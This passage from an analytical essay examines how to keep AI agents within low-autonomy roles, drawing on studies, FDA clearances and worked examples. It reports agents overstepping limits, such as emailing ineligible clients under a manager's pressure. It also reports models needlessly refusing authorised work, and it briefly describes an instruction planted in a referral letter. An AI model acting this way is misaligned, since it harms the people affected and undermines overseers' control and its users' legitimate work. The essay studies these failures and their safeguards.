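People also complain only about failures they notice, so an agent that quietly reads a private folder may never cause a complaint. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users about the same failures, and how often users had encountered each kind was almost unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit. Users also expected the most serious failures, including consequential actions taken without asking, to be the hardest to notice.

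Wang and colleagues found boundary violations in 261 (38%) of their 695 publicly reported incidents. Their category is much broader and includes an image generator that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional photograph. Like the Reddit complaints, these incidents show that agents overreach in real use, but not how often.

### A written purpose and a widening search

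A business may never tell its agent what the limits are. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) simulated a Hong Kong asset management firm with 38 staff and 415 invented contacts, whose agent had to email quarterly results to clients. Only 14 contacts were eligible, because the firm could write just to existing clients who were professional investors and had agreed to marketing.

In one version, the agent's standing instructions listed these three conditions. In the other, they described its job only as helping with client communications and quarterly reporting. A simulated manager then sent up to six messages complaining that the agent had reached too few people. None of the messages permitted it to contact anyone else.

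| Standing instructions | Runs in which the agent searched too widely | Runs in which it emailed ineligible people |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose stated | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Purpose left vague | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

One run reached 220 people when the purpose was vague. The agent usually argued back when the purpose was stated, and in one run it pointed out that the size of the database was "not the relevant measure". The single sentence stating the purpose made a large difference, which is unlikely to be due to chance with 15 runs in each condition, but it did not stop every breach.

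The middle column shows that even with the purpose stated, the agent dropped at least one condition from its searches in every run and retrieved as many as 213 ineligible contacts. Someone who checked only the completed actions, in this case the emails, would have found nothing wrong in 11 of the 15 runs. Reading the emails would not have helped either, because each was well written and the only fault was in who received it.

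A wide search is not always overreach, since a careful employee might also look at the whole list to explain to the manager why so few people qualify. Voroshilov leaves open whether the searches alone would break Hong Kong's privacy law, and counts a breach only when the agent sends an email. The searches still matter for an advisory agent, because reading may be the only way it can overreach. Approval steps often do not cover reading, as in Claude Code's auto mode.

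The study is limited because Voroshilov used mainly one model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored the results alone and has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance. The agent with the vague purpose also had no instruction to break, so its failure was at least partly the firm's. That is a warning for any organisation that describes an agent's job in a sentence and assumes it will infer the rest.

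### Needless questions and withheld work

An agent can also do too little. In Pochampally's scenarios, models held back in 19.4% to 29.0% of the judgments where most of the students would have acted. Two other 2026 studies that Pochampally cites found similar results. Yang and colleagues found that models are good at blocking unauthorised actions but often refuse authorised ones that look risky. Serdar and Mertayak found that when models are asked to judge an action, they wrongly stop authorised work far more often than they wrongly allow unsafe work.

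One of Voroshilov's agents excluded three clients whose records showed undated consent, although its instructions did not require a date. A compliance officer might approve of this caution, but a client waiting for a report might not.

Users seem to mind needless questions less than overreach. In the Reddit study, 1.2% of the complaints were about agents that asked when they should have proceeded, and the experienced users rated this among the least serious failures. But needless questions may add to approval fatigue.

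A low rate of overreach can also come from an agent that seldom completes its task. Cao and colleagues ran one Qwen model in a more elaborate harness that plans the task before carrying it out. Overreach fell from 61% of runs to 8%, but among the runs that stayed within bounds, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%. An organisation that looked only at the overreach rate would think the harness had made the agent much safer, although it had mostly made the agent less useful.

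Smaller changes to the set-up also affect how often agents overreach and which rules they break. On the same tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol overreached in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. In Voroshilov's simulation, which condition the agent ignored depended on the firm's records. When the agent could produce many more names by ignoring the type of investor, it did that and kept to the rule on consent. When it could produce many more only by ignoring consent, it ignored consent in all 15 runs. The same model, given the same instructions, could therefore break different rules at different firms.

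## What makes a restriction hold, and what it costs

If a firm cannot predict which rule its agent will break, it needs limits that hold whatever the agent tries to do. These limits take work to build and maintain, and they block some useful actions along with the harmful ones. The sixth premise of the argument for low-autonomy roles is that the harm a restriction prevents outweighs this work and the loss of useful actions. How much harm it prevents depends on how easily people and agents can get around it.

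### Six kinds of restriction

The table ranks common restrictions by what has to go wrong before someone crosses them, starting with the weakest.

| Restriction | What has to fail | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | A user overlooks or ignores it | Misuse by a user who did not know the tool's purpose | Misuse by a user in a hurry, or any action by an agent |
| Policy or training | Someone forgets it or breaks it under pressure | Misuse by staff who follow rules they know, or a manager's unapproved change | Workarounds that nobody notices, or any action by an agent |
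| Instruction to the model | The model loses or misapplies it | Many out-of-role requests by users, and much overreach by an agent | Overreach after the instruction drops out of the model's context |
| Interface design | A user finds another route | Users' slips and hasty approvals | Workarounds, or an agent that does not go through the interface |
| Automated check | The check misjudges an action | Most dangerous actions by an agent, even if the user would approve them | Actions that the check misses or does not cover |
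| Removed tools and credentials | Someone grants the access, or the agent finds another route to it | Any action by an agent that needs the missing access | Bad advice, and people who act on it |

Labels, policies and instructions work only if a person or a model follows them. Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) comes from the British government team that built Assist, an AI tool for civil servants in more than 200 organisations. The team compares risk warnings to "may contain nuts" labels and considers them "unlikely to be effective alone", partly because few people read them.

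An instruction to a model can restrict users as well as agents, because the model can refuse requests outside its role. But models do not reliably keep to a role that regulators would recognise. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether two popular language models would give the kind of clinical advice that the FDA regulates as a device function. Both readily did so in a range of scenarios, although neither had FDA authorisation.

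An automated check does not rely on the user's attention, and Anthropic's check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. But it has to recognise what an action does. Yan, who ran the experiment on permission rules, also built a program that applies a user's rules to an agent's tools. A language model reads each tool's name and description and labels what the tool can do, so that a rule such as "never delete anything" covers every tool that can delete.

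In a test that deliberately included ambiguous tools, the program allowed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. When uncertain cases went to the user instead, 11% still passed without review, and unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. The program also labeled five of ten difficult tools inconsistently when it classified them repeatedly, so the same rule could block a tool for one user and allow it for another. Yan concludes that the program cannot serve as a security boundary by itself.

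Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, explain why removing access is more reliable. If the agent has no tool for an action, or the tool itself rejects the request, the limit does not depend on what the model understood or remembered. They reason from how the system works and do not measure how often such limits fail in practice. The limits can still fail if an administrator sets up an account wrongly or the software has flaws.

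The organisation that controls these restrictions can also lift them. An administrator who removed a credential, for example, can restore it in a minute. Only an outside party, such as a regulator or a customer with a contract, can hold the organisation to the role it announced for the AI.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program or a person only the access the task needs. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle in a 1975 paper on computer security.

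Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that prepares prescriptions but never issues them. It gives the assistant its own account, which can read the chart the doctor has open and save a draft order. The ordering system sends an order to the pharmacy only when a doctor signs in and submits it. A doctor asks for an antibiotic, and the assistant reads the patient's allergies and kidney results and saves a draft.

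The assistant might lose its instruction to wait, or someone might plant an instruction in a referral letter to send the order at once. If the assistant then tries to submit the draft, the ordering system blocks it because the assistant's account doesn't have permission to submit orders. The draft stays unsent, and the log records the attempt.

Safin and Balta grade such actions on a five-level scale of agency, meaning what a system can see and change. Reading the record is level 3. Saving a draft that someone can discard is level 4, and submitting the order is level 5 because it is hard to undo. The hospital has kept the assistant at level 4 by withholding the credential needed to submit the order.

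Small details can undo this design. If the assistant works under the doctor's own login, it has the doctor's right to submit, and only its instructions stop it from doing so. If it can send email, it could send the draft to a pharmacist, who might treat it as an order. And if the hospital later sets drafts to go out automatically after a day, the doctor's silence counts as approval, as at level 6 of the Sheridan and Verplank scale.

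Even a perfect restriction lets a doctor sign drafts unread. Suppose the assistant drafts 10,000 orders, 5% of them wrong, and doctors catch 34% of the errors, as in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues. Then 330 wrong orders reach the pharmacy, although the assistant never exceeded its role. Withholding the credential also doesn't stop a doctor from using the assistant for a child when the hospital tested it only on adults. The hospital can at least look for unread drafts by having the ordering system log how long each one was open before the doctor signed it.

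Limiting an agent's access can reduce how much supervision it needs. Safin and Balta argue that an agent can run almost unsupervised if it only reads new laws and posts summaries on an internal page, because it cannot alter any official record. In one of their worked examples, a public organisation's agent sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the right department. In one set-up, a specialist approved every email. As the sorting became more accurate, the designers sent only low-confidence cases to a specialist. They also blocked the agent from making unrelated changes to the records.

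Safin and Balta give no error rates for this system, so it is hard to judge whether the designers were right. They treat the emails as reversible because a recipient can correct a mistake. That is true of a misdirected receipt, but not of a document that the recipient should not have seen.

### UpDoc's fixed protocol

UpDoc, which manages insulin for adults with type 2 diabetes, shows how a maker can build a role into a medical product. According to the FDA's clearance documents (2025), a clinician first enters a treatment plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting the dose and the blood sugar target. The patient then reports readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms by voice, chat or keypad. The software calculates the next dose "based solely on a treatment protocol defined by the prescribing healthcare provider".

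Several limits apply regardless of how the conversation goes. An adjustment can change the dose by no more than 20% unless the clinician sets a different limit. Repeated reductions trigger a clinician review. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

With this design, the conversational part cannot invent a dose, but it can pass on a wrong reading. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) identifies this as the main risk from the language model. Suppose a patient on 20 units reports a reading of 118, which is within a typical target range, but the software records 180. The dose could then rise to 24 units when it should stay at 20. If the mistake were repeated over three adjustments, the dose could reach almost 35 units, unless the clinician's maximum stopped it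 earlier. The 20% limit on each adjustment gives people time to notice an error, but a repeated error can still cause harm.

UpDoc sets each new insulin dose without a clinician's approval, so its role is not a low-autonomy one. The clinician approves the plan, and the software applies it until someone changes it. The patient injects the insulin but can hardly check the calculation. Safety therefore depends on tightly limiting what the software can decide.

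It is less clear whether the cleared device contains a language model. In June 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced FDA clearance for the first medical software to use "patient-facing large language models". The FDA's documents confirm the fixed dosing protocol and mention a "Conversation Service", but they do not mention a language model. A government spokesperson later told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device with generative AI. Innolitics based its account of the model largely on company statements, press reports and patents, and at first could not tell whether UpDoc was announcing the December clearance or a newer one.

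The clearance also limits how the role can grow. The FDA approved in advance a list of changes that UpDoc may make without a new application. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, all of them must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic", which means the same inputs always produce the same dose. Some permitted changes are still substantial. UpDoc may update the highest dose a clinician can set, redefine the symptoms of low blood sugar that the software recognises, and add calculations based on the carbohydrates in a meal.

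A major change in intended use requires a new application. UpDoc's announcement describes a platform that also arranges laboratory tests and coordinates with care teams, two functions that do not appear in the December clearance. These functions may not need clearance, or UpDoc may have obtained it separately, but a hospital cannot assume that the FDA has examined them. The FDA does act on some unapproved changes. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual & Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the agency issued a warning letter over unauthorised software changes to a patient-monitoring device.

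### Checking the role after deployment

Rules about product changes do not help when people start using an unchanged product differently. An organisation can detect this by comparing a sample of actual uses with the intended use. Suppose a hospital intends its prescribing assistant for adults and reads a sample of 300 requests each quarter. If 30 of them concern children, the share among all requests that quarter is probably between 7% and 14%.

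The hospital needs to decide beforehand what share will trigger a new approval, because staff can always explain away a small rise. If it had set the trigger at 5%, it would now have to test the assistant on children's doses, block such requests or send them elsewhere. Government Communications similarly recommends that when people use a tool for the wrong task, the team improve the tool for that task or direct people to a more suitable one.

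Logs record what people asked but not what they did with the answer, so they would not have revealed that junior doctors were reading a stock list as a dosing guide. A hospital could ask for a reason each time someone uses an AI tool, as the Quebec clinics did for each prescription, but this adds work, and a hurried doctor may choose whichever reason is quickest to enter.

Regulators have not settled what should trigger a reassessment. The FDA asked for comments on this in September 2025, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. In its 2026 discussion paper, the agency raises the possibility of retesting devices periodically, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for a decline in performance. Lenz notes that current quality rules require new verification after a design change, but the performance of generative AI may drift even when the design stays the same.

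Innolitics has proposed running the same test every night, which could reveal that a supplier had replaced the underlying model without notice, but not that users had begun asking different things. Zhang and colleagues want continuous monitoring to cover software that hospitals develop with their record-system suppliers, and they want the results, including near misses, to be open to outside review.

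A permission with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it. Permissions such as a coding agent's "don't ask again" contribute to role creep because they last until someone withdraws them. If such a rule lapsed after a week, the user would have to renew it to keep it. Utah's agreement with Doctronic also lapses unless the state extends it. Renewal can become a formality, especially once staff depend on a tool. It is more useful if reviewers can also reduce a system's permitted autonomy, as Zheng and colleagues recommend.

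Organisations can also require approval only for plans and irreversible steps. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, four of them irreversible. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people needed 33 seconds for the best prompt. At that rate, reviewing every action would take 110 minutes a day, while reviewing only the irreversible ones would take just over two minutes. This approach fails if the software mistakes an irreversible action for a routine one. According to Innolitics, the FDA is considering testing whether medical agents stop for a person before taking irreversible actions.

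The evidence for these measures is thin. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than they reject permission prompts, but this does not show how many dangerous plans they catch. The closest thing to outcome evidence for monitoring how people use AI is the fall in unresolved red alerts at Penda Health. But clinicians there received both coaching and feedback on their use of AI Consult, and the study cannot separate the two effects. The case for expiry dates, reassessment triggers and audits of actual use still rests on reasoning about how roles widen.

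### What restrictions cost

Leaving the decision to a person makes results worse whenever the system would have decided better alone. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors who had seen the software's advice gave 36 fewer right answers than the software did alone. Results do not suffer in this way when people improve on the advice, as the critical-care doctors did in the sepsis experiment.

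If a system can only advise, its benefit also depends on whether people accept the advice. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, describes a trial by Unsworth and colleagues of an AI adviser for people with type 1 diabetes. Participants accepted 78.7% of its mealtime doses, compared with 93.5% of those from an ordinary calculator, and the AI did not improve their blood sugar. The trial had only 33 participants, too few to show whether the AI would have helped if they had followed it more often, and they may have been right to reject some of its doses.

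Tighter limits block more legitimate work. Anthropic's check wrongly stopped only 0.4% of harmless actions, but at that rate an agent that attempts 200 reviewed actions a day would still be wrongly stopped about four times in a five-day week. UpDoc's lock has more serious consequences, because a patient with a harmless symptom that the plan does not list has to seek medical attention, and any increase in insulin has to wait.

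Rules also need upkeep. Yan collected 538 tools from 36 programs that connect agents to outside services, an average of 15 per program. An agent may also discover new tools as it works. Someone has to decide which rules cover each tool, or build a classifier to do so and correct its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the monitoring they want requires data systems and expertise found mostly in well-funded academic hospitals. Smaller hospitals that serve disadvantaged patients could be left without the software.

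Users blocked by a restriction may turn to an unapproved tool. In the earlier example of the prescribing software, ending 1,000 uses outside the role prevented 160 errors from getting through. If half of those uses moved to a chatbot on a personal phone, with the same error and catch rates, 80 errors would get through again, and none would appear in the hospital's logs.

It is not clear how often restrictions lead staff to use unauthorised AI tools. The Wolters Kluwer survey found that some American health workers use such tools, but it does not show that restrictions were the cause. A hospital can reduce the risk by offering a suitable approved tool when it refuses another.

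### Tested autonomy and nominal supervision

An automatic function with good limits and thorough testing can be safer than one whose supervisor rarely has time to check it. Some of the best evidence comes from insulin dosing. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial with 32 adults who had type 2 diabetes. Clinicians adjusted the insulin dose as usual for half of them. The others reported to a smart speaker every day, and its software adjusted the dose by fixed rules that their clinician had approved.

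After eight weeks, 81% of the patients with the speaker had their blood sugar under control, compared with 25% of the others. The software changed each patient's dose 7.3 times on average, versus 1.6 times in the other group. Neither group had a severe episode of low blood sugar. Much of the benefit probably came from more frequent adjustment, since clinicians usually change doses at visits three to six months apart. If a clinician had to approve every change, some of that delay could return.

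The trial was small, and the people who led it founded UpDoc. It compared the software with infrequent care, not with a clinician who checked each automatic change, so it shows that waiting for a clinician can lead to worse results, but not that removing an attentive one is safe. UpDoc's application to the FDA included no clinical testing and relied on the device's similarity to an earlier dose calculator.

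The FDA has also cleared SmartAdjust, software that doses insulin automatically for people with type 2 diabetes. The FDA reports that participants' blood sugar improved during a study of the software, which caused no serious adverse events. The study compared participants with their own condition beforehand, so other changes in their care may explain part of the improvement.

One reply is that trials this small cannot detect rare, severe failures. The 16 patients with the speaker spent a combined total of about 900 days in the trial. By the earlier 3/*n* rule, 900 days without a severe episode are consistent with a rate of up to one in 300 days, or more than one a year for each patient. A person might also notice a strange error that no test covered, as people did when they recognised the false missile alarm.

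This reply assumes that the person would catch the rare error, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. But even a low catch rate can justify review if a failure would be severe enough. Let *s* be the share of actions that would cause a severe failure, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *H* the cost of one failure. Let *k* be the cost of a review, including delay and good actions wrongly refused. Review is worthwhile if

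*s* × *c* × *H* > *k*.

Suppose one action in 10,000 would cause $1 million of damage. A reviewer who catches half of these harmful actions saves $50 per review on average, and one who catches a tenth saves $10. Either reviewer could be worth paying for if a review takes less than a minute. If the damage were only $1,000, even the better reviewer would save just five cents per review. The sixth premise is therefore much more plausible for a few severe, irreversible actions than for every action a system takes. It becomes less plausible if the organisation relaxes its other safeguards because someone is reviewing.

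The other reply concerns accountability. Zheng and colleagues argue that an agent should have no more autonomy than its organisation is prepared to answer for. This is a good reason to make a named person responsible for the system, but that person need not approve each action. Nominal supervision can lead to the misplaced blame Green describes. A clinician who sets an insulin plan has the knowledge and time to judge it, so it is fairer to hold the clinician responsible for the plan and the maker responsible for software that fails to follow it.
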